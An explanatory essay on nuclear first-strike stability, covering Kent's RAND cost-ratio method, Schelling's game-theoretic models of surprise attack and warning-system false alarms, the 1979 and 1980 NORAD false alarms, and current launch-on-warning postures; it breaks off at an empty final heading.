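Ellsberg's numbers were hard to estimate, and he had not said how to get them from a list of weapons. In the 1980s a RAND group led by Glenn Kent, a retired air force general, tried to work out a method. Kent had sat in on Schelling's courses at Harvard in the early 1960s. In his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008), he recalled taking to heart Schelling's advice that a country should worry when its enemy worries that his own forces are vulnerable.

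Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, compared how badly a superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. They called first-strike stability a more demanding standard than deterrence, and said that it exists when neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. Because this definition depends on perceived motives, forces that gave neither side a reason to attack could still be unstable if one government misread the other. Kent and Thaler developed the method in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989).

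To find the costs, an analyst first simulates an attack on the enemy's forces and counts the weapons each side has left. The analyst then calculates what share of the things each country values would be destroyed by the weapons that next land on it. Canavan did this for missiles with several warheads each in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*. One natural index is the cost of striking first divided by the cost of being struck first. If peace costs nothing, this ratio is the critical probability described earlier, calculated here from the weapons.

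Putting several warheads on each missile can make a force more vulnerable to a first strike. In an example from Kent's memoir, a treaty limits each side to 800 units of destructive power. A side could put them on 100 large missiles with eight units each or on 800 small missiles with one unit each. An enemy with 800 units could aim eight at every large missile but only one at every small missile. Kent argued that if the missiles stood at fixed sites, both sides would choose the small ones. In 1983 a presidential commission headed by Brent Scowcroft instead supported putting M-X missiles, with ten warheads each, in underground silos. Kent thought this reduced first-strike stability because it put more of the American force in a small number of places.

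The table below follows the same steps with invented figures for two identical rivals. Each warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. The attacker aims two warheads at each missile if the missiles carry ten warheads each. If the rival instead has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, the attacker aims one warhead at each of 500 missiles. Both sides then fire all their remaining warheads at each other's cities. There, n warheads destroy a share 1 − e^(−n/500) of what the country values, so each additional warhead does a little less damage than the last.

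| Each side's force | Warheads landing on the side that strikes first | Warheads landing on the side struck first | Loss from striking first | Loss from being struck first | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 missiles, ten warheads each | 90 | 800 | 16% | 80% | 0.21 |
| 50 missiles, ten warheads each | 45 | 400 | 9% | 55% | 0.16 |
| 100 missiles, ten warheads each, and a defence that stops 80 warheads | 10 | 720 | 2% | 76% | 0.03 |
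| 1,000 missiles, one warhead each | 650 | 500 | 73% | 63% | 1.15 |

The first and last forces have the same number of warheads. With ten on each missile, an attacker uses 200 warheads to destroy 910. With one on each missile, it uses 500 to destroy 350, so it reduces its own arsenal more than its enemy's. The ratio is then above 1, and striking first is the worse choice even for a government that is certain of being attacked.

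Halving the number of ten-warhead missiles makes any war less destructive but lowers the ratio slightly. Kent and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s. They found no undue instability, but warned that cuts alone would do little to improve stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more than the total number. They wanted any cuts to come with better basing.

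Missile defences have a larger effect in the table, because 80 interceptors can stop most of a retaliation by 90 warheads but only a tenth of an attack by 800. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, judged that stability was robust at the time and that a nationwide defence built by either superpower against the other would generally erode it. They thought some level of defence might be sufficient against accidental launches or attacks by smaller powers without upsetting the balance between the superpowers, but the first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level.

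The ratio does not include q. Two forces with a ratio of 0.2 may stay at peace for decades if neither government has reason to put the chance of attack above a few per cent. The ratio also omits the value of peace, which Ellsberg had left free to vary, so a revolt in Eastern Europe that changed that value would not affect the ratio. It depends, too, on the analyst's guesses about how an attacker would divide its warheads between enemy missiles and cities. Finally, it treats the decision to strike as a calculation, whereas Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, modelled decision-makers who might strike out of desperation or fatalism without comparing the costs.

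### Would anyone accept 20 million deaths?

Many people find the calculation absurd because they think no leader would regard 20 million deaths as a tolerable loss. To them, a critical probability of 0.2 describes a choice that nobody would make. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losses on that scale in the Second World War, but this is a weak answer because Germany imposed those losses by invading. The country's survival does not show that its leaders would choose to start a war that would bring similar losses in a few days.

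A better answer is that the leader in the example cannot be sure of losing nobody, whichever option he chooses. If he believes there is an even chance that the enemy will attack, waiting carries an even chance of losing 100 million people. He may find 20 million deaths intolerable and still prefer them to that risk. But this answer works only if he already thinks an attack likely. If he puts the chance at 5 per cent, the expected loss is 5 million lives from waiting and 20 million from striking, so the arithmetic, like the objection, favours waiting.

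The objection can also be expressed within Ellsberg's scheme. A leader might consider the loss of 20 million people so close to the end of his country that another 80 million would hardly make it worse. If he values the two outcomes at −90 and −100, his critical risk is 0.9, whereas counting deaths alone gives 0.2. He might also give extra weight to deaths that his own order would cause. Much of the disagreement between Wohlstetter and critics such as Brodie is about how leaders value such losses, which no simulated exchange can show.

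A cautious leader would also doubt the figure of 20 million. If he thinks there is one chance in four that the attack will go badly and cost 90 million lives, the expected loss from striking first rises to 37.5 million and the critical probability to about 0.38. Wohlstetter warned against overrating this uncertainty. An attacker can study the victim's weaknesses and choose when to strike, so he faces less uncertainty than the defender, and American ignorance about Soviet missiles would not deter the Soviets. Still, the attacker cannot rehearse the whole attack and has to get it right the first time.

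These doubts raise the critical probability, perhaps by a lot, but not to 1, so a government with strong reasons to expect an attack might still strike first. It is less obvious why a government would have such reasons if its rival also prefers peace to even the most successful first strike it could launch.

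## Two rational players who fear each other: Schelling's game

Schelling began his 1958 paper with a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the man wants to shoot, and so shoot first. He may also think the man thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and this chain of "he thinks we think" can continue indefinitely.

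Both men would prefer that nobody fired. Yet each may be tempted to shoot first. The temptation is too weak to act on by itself, but it seems it could grow as each man allows for the other's fear, then for the other's fear of his own fear, until one of them shoots. Schelling noticed that business partners who could each run off with the firm's money are in the same position, as are gang members who could each inform on the rest.

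Schelling was looking for this growth of suspicion between rational players, which he called a "multiplier". The word comes from Keynesian economics, in which extra investment raises a country's income by more than the amount invested. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) shows that Schelling spent the 1940s building models of this kind and later applied their methods to nuclear strategy.

### Adding up suspicions

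One way to start is to give each link in the chain a probability. Let P1 be the chance that the burglar really prefers to shoot. Let P2 be the chance that he thinks the man really prefers to shoot, P3 the chance that he thinks the man thinks that he does, and so on. If any one of these would make the burglar fire, the chance that he fires is

1 − (1 − P1)(1 − P2)(1 − P3)…

Schelling gave this up because "nothing generates the series". Each term is a separate guess, not determined by the earlier ones. If every term is 10 per cent, three terms give a 27 per cent chance of a shot, ten give 65 per cent, and an endless series makes a shot certain. If the first term is 10 per cent and each later term is half the one before, an endless series gives only about 19 per cent. The man on the stairs cannot tell which pattern is right, so he can reach almost any conclusion by choosing his guesses. He would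 stop when he ran out of time or patience.

A game can be designed to fix the terms. A spin of a roulette wheel could decide whether one player learns the other's true preferences, a second spin whether the other finds out that he has learned them, and so on. Schelling thought such games were too special to help much with the general problem. He wanted a model that started with a few fixed numbers, from which the players could work out everything they should expect of each other.

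### The payoffs and the basic danger

Two players, A and B, each choose whether to attack or hold back. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −h, h |
| **A attacks** | h, −h | 0, 0 |

Peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and a war that both sides start at once is worth 0 to each. Because 0 is the value of that simultaneous war, a positive h means only that surprising the enemy is better than both sides attacking at once. The attacker could still be worse off than before the war.

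In the previous section's example, a side loses 20 million people if it strikes first, 60 million if both sides strike together, and 100 million if it is struck first. On this scale, those losses make h two thirds, even though a successful attacker still loses 20 million people. Schelling used h = 0.5 in his own examples.

Schelling assumed that the players will hold back if both can see that this is the best outcome for both of them. He also assumed that each player has some probability, P, of attacking even when he should not. He left the cause open. The player might be irrational, a subordinate might launch the weapons by mistake, or the payoff table might be wrong and the player might really prefer war. Schelling did not include the opposite failure, in which a player fails to attack when he otherwise would, like a burglar who forgot to load his gun. He thought that including it would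 make restraint easier.

Both players know both values of P. P is only the danger that exists before anyone reacts to it, so this assumption leaves open whether the players will add to the danger by fearing each other. If they did not know P, each would have to guess what the other guessed about it, and the endless series of guesses would return.

Suppose that A expects B to try to hold back. B will still attack with probability P. If A holds back too, A receives 1 when B does not attack and −h when B does. If A attacks, A receives h when B does not attack and 0 when B does. So attacking costs A 1 − h if B was harmless and saves A h if B was not. A should hold back when

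(1 − P) × (1 − h) > P × h, which simplifies to P < 1 − h.

The critical probability in this game is therefore 1 − h. With h at two thirds it is one third, the same figure as from the count of deaths in the previous section. The chance of an enemy attack was given there, but in this game the players are given only P and have to work out whether the other side will attack for any further reason.

### Three cases

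When h is 0.5, each side can tolerate a P of up to 0.5 in the other. The table shows the outcomes of Schelling's three main cases when the payoffs account for the chance that a player who intends to hold back attacks anyway.

| P for A | P for B | A's payoff if both mean to hold back | A's payoff if A attacks instead | B's payoff if both mean to hold back | B's payoff if B attacks instead | Result |
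|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.40 | Both hold back |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Both attack |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.40 | Both attack |

When P is 0.2 on both sides, neither gains by attacking. The value of 0.64 is the chance that neither side attacks by mistake, 0.8 × 0.8, since the chance of surprising the other side by accident cancels the chance of being surprised. War still breaks out 36 per cent of the time, but all of that danger was there at the start, and the players' knowledge of it has not made it worse.

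When P is 0.8 on both sides, each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both end up with 0, although they would have had 0.04 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after two prisoners who each have a reason to accuse the other and both go to jail for longer as a result. A binding agreement would let them both hold back, if the players had time to make one and someone to enforce it.

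In the lopsided case, B is the dangerous player but does not want to attack, because it would get 0.46 from mutual restraint and 0.40 from attacking a side that meant to hold back. A still has good reason to fear B, because the chance that B will attack anyway is 80 per cent, which is too high for A to hold back. A therefore attacks. B can foresee this and attacks too, because a simultaneous war is better for B than waiting to be hit.

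### Why fear does not compound

In the first case, A considers whether B's 20 per cent chance of attacking justifies striking first. It does not, because it is below the limit of 50 per cent. B can do the same sum, so B knows that A will not attack out of fear. B then has only A's own 20 per cent chance of attacking to worry about, which is also below the limit. A can work this out in turn, and however far they continue this reasoning, neither finds a new reason to attack.

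If B's probability is 0.8, A attacks after the first step. The chance of an attack is then 100 per cent, so later suspicions can't raise it. Schelling concluded that either the basic danger is enough to make at least one player attack, or neither attacks except by the original chance. Only the larger of the two probabilities affects what the players decide. They both attack if it is even slightly over the limit and hold back if it is under.

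As Wilson points out, the game failed to produce the spiral of mutual fear that Schelling wanted, and he went on to build a different model. Most retellings leave this out. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, describe a trap in which each side's fear of the other's fear gives it more reason to strike, "ad infinitum", and offer Schelling's burglar as the classic analogy. RAND's online summary of Schelling's paper includes the question about a multiplier but not the answer. The paper's opening pages describe the spiral so vividly that a reader could easily mistake it for the conclusion.

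If A's probability stays at 0.2 and B's rises to 0.49, both sides still hold back, and the chance of war is 59 per cent. At 0.51 war is certain, and the value of the game drops from about 0.26 for A and 0.55 for B to zero for both. The size of the first-strike advantage determines where this jump occurs. If surprise is worth nearly as much as peace, it comes much sooner. With h at 0.95 the limit is 5 per cent, so fear of a known 6 per cent chance that one side will attack by mistake is enough to make both attack on purpose.

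Schelling checked the result with a version in which the players take turns, each turn standing for one more round of "he thinks I think". A can attack or pass, then B can, and so on until B takes the last turn. The players reason backwards from the end. At the last turn, B no longer fears an attack from A and prefers peace, so B attacks only with its basic probability. One turn earlier, A knows this and compares the danger with what it can tolerate. One turn before that, B knows what A will decide. The outcome is again all or nothing, with either both players passing at every turn or whoever moves first attacking at once.

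The number of turns matters only because each one is another opportunity for error. Suppose A never attacks by mistake and B has a 10 per cent chance of doing so at each of its turns. Schelling applied his earlier limits to this version, but strictly A's limit should be lower, because a side that attacks in its turn always catches the other waiting. That limit is (1 − h)/(1 + h), or one third when h is 0.5. With three of B's turns still to come, the total chance of a mistaken attack is 27 per cent, so A passes. With four, it is 34 per cent, so A attacks immediately. The added risk of error accounts for the whole change, and suspicion plays no part. When Schelling fixed the total chance of error and spread it over the turns, the number of turns no longer affected the outcome.

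### Peace with and without a need for trust

The result assumes that two players who can both see the best outcome will choose it. If A were convinced that B would attack, A would attack too, since 0 is better than −h. If B were equally convinced about A, both would attack and prove each other right. When h is below 1 and the basic danger is under the limit, the game therefore has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices that neither player would want to change alone. Both players hold back in one and attack in the other.

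In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) identify this structure as the stag hunt. In the usual story, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts. Both prefer the stag, but each is tempted to go after a hare if he doubts that the other will stay. Thomas Hobbes expected the bad equilibrium, a war of every man against every man, wherever people had no government over them. Schelling assumed the good equilibrium, and called this a fairly modest demand on the players' rationality, but he admitted that it was questionable when peace is only a little better than a successful surprise attack.

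Under Schelling's payoffs, A should hold back if the chance that B will not attack is greater than h. If h is 0.5 and there is no risk of a mistaken attack, A needs to be only slightly more than 50 per cent sure that B means to hold back. If B has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, A must be more than 62.5 per cent sure. At a 45 per cent chance, the figure rises to about 91 per cent. Under this rule, both players hold back in all these cases, but as the chance of a mistake approaches 50 per cent, they need almost complete confidence in each other's intentions.

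The game's bad equilibrium is the weakest point in the claim that rational players are safe from a spiral, but it does not create a spiral. A spiral needs something that changes what the players believe, and in this game they have nothing left to learn, so no process moves them from the good equilibrium to the bad one. Baliga and Sjöström do derive a spiral of fear, which they call Schelling's dilemma, but only after making each side unsure of the other's payoffs.

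When h is below 1, talking can be enough to prevent a shooting, because the man and the burglar each lack only assurance that the other won't shoot. Schelling thought that if they could compare their understanding of the situation, they could agree not to shoot, and neither would have any reason to break the agreement.

When h is above 1, each side would rather carry out a successful surprise attack than live in peace. Attacking is then the dominant choice, meaning that it is better both if the other side holds back, because h is more than 1, and if the other side attacks, because 0 is more than −h. Both players therefore attack and get 0, even with no risk of error and no suspicion, although each would have got 1 if both had held back. Without enforcement, promises not to attack would be worthless, because each side would want to break its own and would also fear that the other side would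 do the same.

Later writers often overlook the difference between the two ranges. According to Wilson, the political scientist Robert Jervis credits Schelling with treating surprise attack as a prisoner's dilemma that the players face once. That fits an h above 1 and the case in which both sides have an 80 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, but it does not fit the man and the burglar, who both want to avoid a shooting. Two governments that would both rather have peace may need only to convince each other of that, but if each would be glad to destroy the other and get away with it, they need an enforceable treaty or weapons that make success impossible.

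### Why a side might want to be worse at surprise

So far an attack on a side that is holding back has always achieved surprise. Suppose instead that it does so with probability Q, and that an attack the victim detects in time leads to the same result as a simultaneous war, worth 0. The expected gain from attacking is then Qh instead of h. If Q is the same for both sides, Schelling's condition for holding back becomes

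P < 1 − Qh.

With h at 0.5, cutting Q from 1 to 0.4 raises the limit on P from 0.5 to 0.8. The effect is greater when h is above 1. If h is 1.5 and surprise is certain to work, both sides attack. If surprise works only half the time, Qh is 0.75, and both sides hold back as long as P is below 0.25. The lower Q turns a prisoner's dilemma into a situation in which the governments can trust each other, even though their desires haven't changed.

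The game does not model bases, missiles or submarines, so the vulnerability of weapons can affect it only through the values of h and Q. Wilson shows that Schelling wrote the paper in London between February and April 1958, several months before Wohlstetter wrote his, and argues that Schelling then knew little or nothing of RAND's work on protecting forces for a second strike. Schelling connected stability with secure forces after he arrived at RAND later that year, but the game already supports the connection. If enough of a force would survive a surprise attack, striking first gains an attacker little more than a simultaneous war would, so h is small. Good radar or quick-reacting bombers reduce Q.

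Two rivals will seldom be equally good at surprise. For unequal cases Schelling gives a general rule, in which P is the other side's chance of attacking by mistake. A player should hold back if

P ÷ (1 − P) < cost of attacking by mistake ÷ cost of holding back by mistake.

A player who attacks by mistake loses the value of peace minus the value of attacking a side that was holding back. A player who holds back by mistake loses the value of a simultaneous war minus the value of being attacked while holding back. Schelling also gives a shortcut with a separate 1 − Qh for each side, but it is exact only when the two values of Q are equal.

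Suppose that h is 0.5, that A always achieves surprise and that B does so only one time in five. A loses 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it attacks by mistake and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if it holds back by mistake. The ratio is 5, so A can tolerate a P of up to 83 per cent in B. For B the two losses are 0.9 and 0.5, so the ratio is 1.8 and the limit is 64 per cent. If B were as good at surprise as A, both limits would be 50 per cent. Because B is worse at it, A has less to fear and B has less to gain by attacking, so both are more willing to wait.

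A side can therefore gain by giving up some of its own ability to surprise. In Schelling's example, A has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake and B has a 60 per cent chance. A would get 0.12 if both meant to hold back and 0.20 by attacking, so A attacks. B foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0. Now suppose that A could not surprise B even if it tried. A would then get 0 by attacking and 0.08 if both meant to hold back, so it holds back. B can see that A has no reason to attack, so B also holds back and gets 0.56. Both sides do better than the 0 they got when A could surprise B.

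This lowers A's payoff from mutual restraint slightly, from 0.12 to 0.08, because any attack it launches by mistake will no longer catch B off guard. With h at 0.5, the method works only if B's chance of attacking by mistake is between 50 and 67 per cent. Below that range A would have held back anyway, and above it A would attack even without surprise, to avoid being caught waiting. At 80 per cent, as in the earlier lopsided case, no change A made to its own forces would be enough.

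The other side must also be able to see the change. If A weakened its forces in secret, B would still expect an attack and try to strike first. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on the firm's vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business. Similarly, a country might pay to improve its enemy's warning system, because A's ability to surprise B is part of what causes the war in the example.

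### People who get nervous

Schelling did find a simple model in which fear grows. Suppose the man on the stairs acts on nerves rather than calculation, and the more nervous he is, the more likely he is to shoot. The burglar sees this and becomes more nervous too. The man notices and gets even more nervous.

An invented example illustrates the multiplier. Each man has a 5 per cent chance of shooting when calm, and fear adds half of the chance he thinks the other man has of shooting. After they look at each other once, each man's chance rises to 7.5 per cent. After a second look it is 8.75 per cent, and it eventually settles at 10 per cent, twice the original danger. If fear adds nine tenths of the other man's chance, each man's chance settles at 50 per cent. If fear adds all of it, the chance never settles and rises by five points with every look until somebody fires.

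In this model neither man chooses his best strategy. A calculating man with h at 0.5 who saw a 10 per cent chance that the burglar would shoot would not shoot, and that chance would not make him any more likely to. The nervous man becomes slightly more likely to shoot whether or not shooting makes sense. Schelling doubted that a rational player could behave like this, as if he took another look at the burglar and then adjusted a roulette wheel that decided whether he fired.

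*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) offers some evidence of how people behave when fear is the only reason to attack. In its experiment, two players earned money over many rounds, and in any round either could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all his earnings and could no longer strike back. Abbink and colleagues report that a player who cared only about money would never have done this, yet fear led as many as 80 per cent of the subjects to strike. Abbink and de Haan found no sign of pure nastiness, so most of those who struck were protecting themselves against malice that did not exist.

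The subjects may have been calculating, even though this looks like nervousness. They did not know how likely their opponent was to strike, and by Schelling's rule a player who put the chance high enough was right to strike first, although he had misjudged his opponent. The stakes were also only a few dollars, so the results are weak evidence of how carefully a government would think before starting a nuclear war. The experiment does show that people can attack each other out of fear when neither has anything else to gain. In the calculating model, this happens only when the players believe that the basic danger is large.

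A government might behave like the nervous man even if every person in it is rational. Schelling imagined one that decides by vote. Its members disagree about how much danger would justify an attack, so more of them vote to attack as the danger grows, but the result also depends on who happens to be absent. The chance of a majority for war therefore rises smoothly with the chance that the enemy will attack. If the enemy decides in the same way, an increase in either side's chance of attacking raises the other's. Schelling also found that a single rational decision-maker could produce the same effect by relying on a warning system that sometimes gives false alarms.

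## Warning systems: how false alarms let fear grow

A warning system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, in which case the government does nothing, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft, in which case the government may "retaliate" against a country that has not attacked. Schelling's second model uses R for the chance that the system recognises a real attack in time to prevent surprise, and B for the chance that a false alarm leads the government to attack.

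Better equipment can reduce both errors, but with its existing equipment a government can reduce one only by increasing the other. If it responds to fainter evidence, it detects more real attacks, which raises R, but it also mistakes more seagulls for attackers, which raises B.

In the first game, fear below the limit had no effect, because a rational player either attacked or held back. With a warning system, a rational government can become slightly more likely to attack without deciding to. It decides only how much evidence to require before attacking, and that decision changes the chance that it attacks by mistake.

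### Going round the loop

Suppose a government's critical probability is 20 per cent, so it should respond to an alarm if the alarm raises the chance of an attack above that level. If it put the chance at 1 per cent before the alarm, the warning reading must be about 25 times as likely during an attack as in peacetime to justify a response. If it put the chance at 10 per cent, a reading little more than twice as likely is enough.

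A frightened government is therefore right to require less evidence. But doing so raises its B and makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has a reason to require less evidence too. This leaves the first government in greater danger than it was at the start.

An invented example shows how much false alarms can increase the danger. Each side gets one reading from its sensors. Readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in peacetime and on 2 during an attack, so the two curves overlap. Each side has a 2 per cent chance of attacking for reasons unrelated to alarms. If each allows only for that 2 per cent, it will strike on any reading above 2.25, which detects 40 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1.2 per cent of the time. But the other side may also strike on a false alarm, so the chance of being attacked is 3.2 per cent. As both sides keep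 lowering their thresholds in response, that chance rises to 4.2 per cent, then 5.0, and finally settles at about 9. By then each side detects 71 per cent of real attacks and has a false alarm 7 per cent of the time.

Under Schelling's condition, the loop settles if the two sides' reactions, multiplied together, come to less than 1. If each side's B rises by 0.8 of a point for every point added to the other's, the product is 0.64 and each round adds less than the last. With a rise of 1.2 points, the product is 1.44 and each round adds more.

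The vulnerability of the forces sets the critical probability. If that is 0.1 in the example, the danger rises from 2 per cent to 5.2 per cent after one round and 10.6 per cent after the second. The danger then exceeds the critical probability, so striking is the better choice before anyone has checked the warning system. If both sides protect their weapons and the critical probability rises to 0.95, false alarms add almost nothing to the original 2 per cent.

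The example keeps the critical probability fixed, but Schelling noticed a complication. A side with a more sensitive system is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake brings less benefit. If the rival gains a lot of R for very little extra B, this can be a reason to require more evidence, so fear does not have to compound in the model, although it usually does.

### What each side can see of the other

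So far, each side has watched the other's settings and adjusted to them without asking how the other would react. Schelling also considered a case in which each side knows what the other's equipment can do but not what orders its operators have. Each must then choose a setting while assuming that the other is choosing one too. If the loop of adjustments would have settled at some point, that point is also an equilibrium of this game, so two sides that reason well enough could go straight to it.

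Both sides would be better off with less sensitive systems. In the example, the chance that neither side attacks is 96 per cent if neither has a warning system and 83 per cent once the loop has settled. But each side gains by making its own system more sensitive, whatever the other does. Schelling explained this in economists' terms. A side's precautions against false alarms benefit its rival, while its precautions against surprise harm its rival, and each side considers only the effects on itself.

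Two identical rivals who could make an enforceable bargain would do best to give up warning systems altogether. In Schelling's payoffs, whatever one side gains by surprise the other loses. For identical sides these gains and losses cancel, so they can gain only by reducing the chance of war. The bargain changes if one side is more likely to attack for other reasons, since the other side may then want to keep some warning. It fails if a surprise attack is worth more than peace (h above 1), because without warning systems surprise would be certain to work and both sides would attack.

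Enforcement is the harder problem. Inspectors can count radars, but R and B depend largely on how long a government will wait to be sure an alarm is real and what risks it will accept in an emergency, which nobody can observe in advance. If a breach matters, the result is a war, and by then it is too late to enforce the agreement.

Schelling concluded that the two sides might have to improve the equipment instead, with the richer side perhaps paying for the other's. Even this may leave them with a higher B than before, if the improvement lowers B at every level of R but makes each further gain in R bring more false alarms. A third possible attacker makes any bargain harder, since neither side can then safely give up its warning system. Schelling compared this to two armed watchmen in a dark building, who would be safer from each other if both were slower to shoot but also have to think about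 burglars.

### Where the idea of stability came from

Wilson's *Keynes Goes Nuclear* argues that many historians have mistakenly treated the idea of stability between nuclear rivals as part of the logic of rational deterrence. Schelling had earlier worked on Keynesian models, in which spending depends on income and income depends on spending. He compared the slopes of two crossing curves to test whether such an economy would return to equilibrium after a disturbance. In 1958 he applied the same test to nuclear rivals, drawing one curve for each side's probability of attacking on a false alarm. Wilson adds that other strategists soon used the word "stability" to justify the deployments they already preferred.

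The evidence for this origin is good, because the second model uses the methods of Schelling's economic papers of the 1940s and drops the assumption that each player anticipates the other. The idea may still owe something to rational deterrence, since players in the guessing game do anticipate each other and can reach the same equilibrium. A model's origin also does not affect whether its conclusions are right.

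Wilson's history shows that "stability" is ambiguous. In the economist's sense, a balance is stable if it returns to the same point after a shock, but that point may be dangerous, like the 9 per cent in the example. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* quotes Schelling's later recollection that "we all knew what was meant by stability", but finds that strategists never agreed on a definition. Wilson has since gone further. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says that the leading advocates of arms control protected existing institutions and shut out more radical change. His criticism concerns how the idea was used, so the model could be sound even if he is right.

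### Bombers that turn back

Schelling (1960) wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident becomes dangerous when a government feels it must act before it knows what has happened. Schelling therefore distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Keeping armed bombers in the air might cause more crashes but make war less likely, because a government with part of its force safely airborne can wait to learn what has happened.

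The US Air Force already had a way to respond to an alarm without attacking. Under the procedure Wohlstetter calls "fail-safe", bombers took off on a serious but uncertain warning and returned to base unless specifically ordered to continue. The alternative was to send them towards their targets with orders to continue unless recalled.

Radio failures are more dangerous when bomber crews need a message to turn back than when they need one to continue. Suppose 500 bombers take off on a false alarm and each has one chance in a thousand of missing a message. If the crews need a message to turn back, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one bomber flies on and starts a war. After ten such alarms, the chance is over 99 per cent. If the crews need a message to continue, the same faults do no harm in a false alarm, and in a real war an average of only half a bomber out of 500 would turn back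 by mistake.

Fail-safe weakens the link between R and B. The bombers can take off on weak evidence, which protects them, while the government waits for better evidence before deciding to attack. Wohlstetter thought this reduced the danger but did not remove it, since governments could still misjudge what they saw. A rival watching hundreds of bombers take off also cannot see their orders. In 1958 the Soviet Union protested against such flights, relying on a news report that Wohlstetter calls inaccurate.

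Leaders cannot launch missiles on a warning and decide later whether to attack, because nobody can reliably recall a missile. If an attack is likely to destroy the missiles in their silos, waiting for clear evidence of one may mean losing them.

### November 1979 and June 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres falsely showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. The screens were part of the warning network of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that this warning was harder to doubt than earlier false ones because it had the pattern of an attack designed to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

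According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the computer at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, transmitted test data for three minutes. Missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellites had not confirmed any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. NORAD took eight minutes from the first false data to say with confidence that no attack was under way. A technician had loaded a training exercise onto the operational computer. NORAD's commander, Hartinger, later listed a separate test facility as one of the remedies.

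The second case began at about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. A Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater describes how a display at Strategic Air Command's headquarters showed two missiles approaching from submarines and, 18 seconds later, showed more. When asked, NORAD had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles approaching, while the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. Officers could see that the displays disagreed and that the sensors had detected nothing. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had caused the alarm, and the same fault caused another three days later.

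One of these alarms nearly reached the president. The National Security Archive's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) reprints an account of the night William Odom, a military aide, telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, with the warning. Brzezinski asked for confirmation and wanted to be sure the bombers were taking off. Odom called back to say that 2,200 missiles were on their way. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no missiles.

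The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to 9 November, and the account attributes the false alarm to exercise tapes, as in the November case. But the November alarm came mid-morning in Washington, so a call at night fits June better. The number of missiles reported also fits June, since the faulty chip was putting twos in place of zeros.

In 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that the automated parts of the system would sometimes give misleading indications. Time reported that Brown also assured Carter that nobody would do anything irreversible based on ambiguous computer data. Both cases support that assurance, because the forces took only steps they could reverse and people checked the computer data against independent sensors.

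But neither alarm came when American leaders expected an attack within hours. If they had put the chance of an attack that morning at one in a million, evidence 10,000 times as likely in an attack as in peacetime would have raised it to only about 1 per cent. In a crisis, if they had already put the chance at 1 per cent, the same evidence would have raised it to 99 per cent. The checks worked during both alarms, but in fairly calm conditions, and the loop is most dangerous in a crisis.

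The other side could also react to the alerts. The National Security Archive records that the Soviet leadership complained after the November incident. Schelling had worried about what would happen if both sides went on full alert. Each would be safe from surprise while it stayed on alert, but whichever stood down first would give the other a chance to attack. He wanted the two governments to agree in advance on a joint timetable for standing down.

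### Launching on warning

A launch-on-warning posture allows a government to fire its missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take much less. Within that time, the government must detect the missiles, assess the warning, decide whether to fire, and launch.

The United States can launch its missiles on warning of an attack but says that it does not depend on doing so. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, said that American forces could withstand a first attack and still respond. Russia's doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions in which it might use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's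 armed forces said that China was working towards an "early warning counterstrike". China's satellites could reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes.

For China this is a large change. It long relied on a small force that would retaliate after an attack, perhaps much later, and its declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. A launch on a false alarm would break that policy without anyone intending to. More silos and better sensors may make China's force harder to destroy, but they also give China a B that its rivals must take into account. With three such systems, if any two governments agreed to make theirs less sensitive, each would still be watching the third.

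### What faster machines would change

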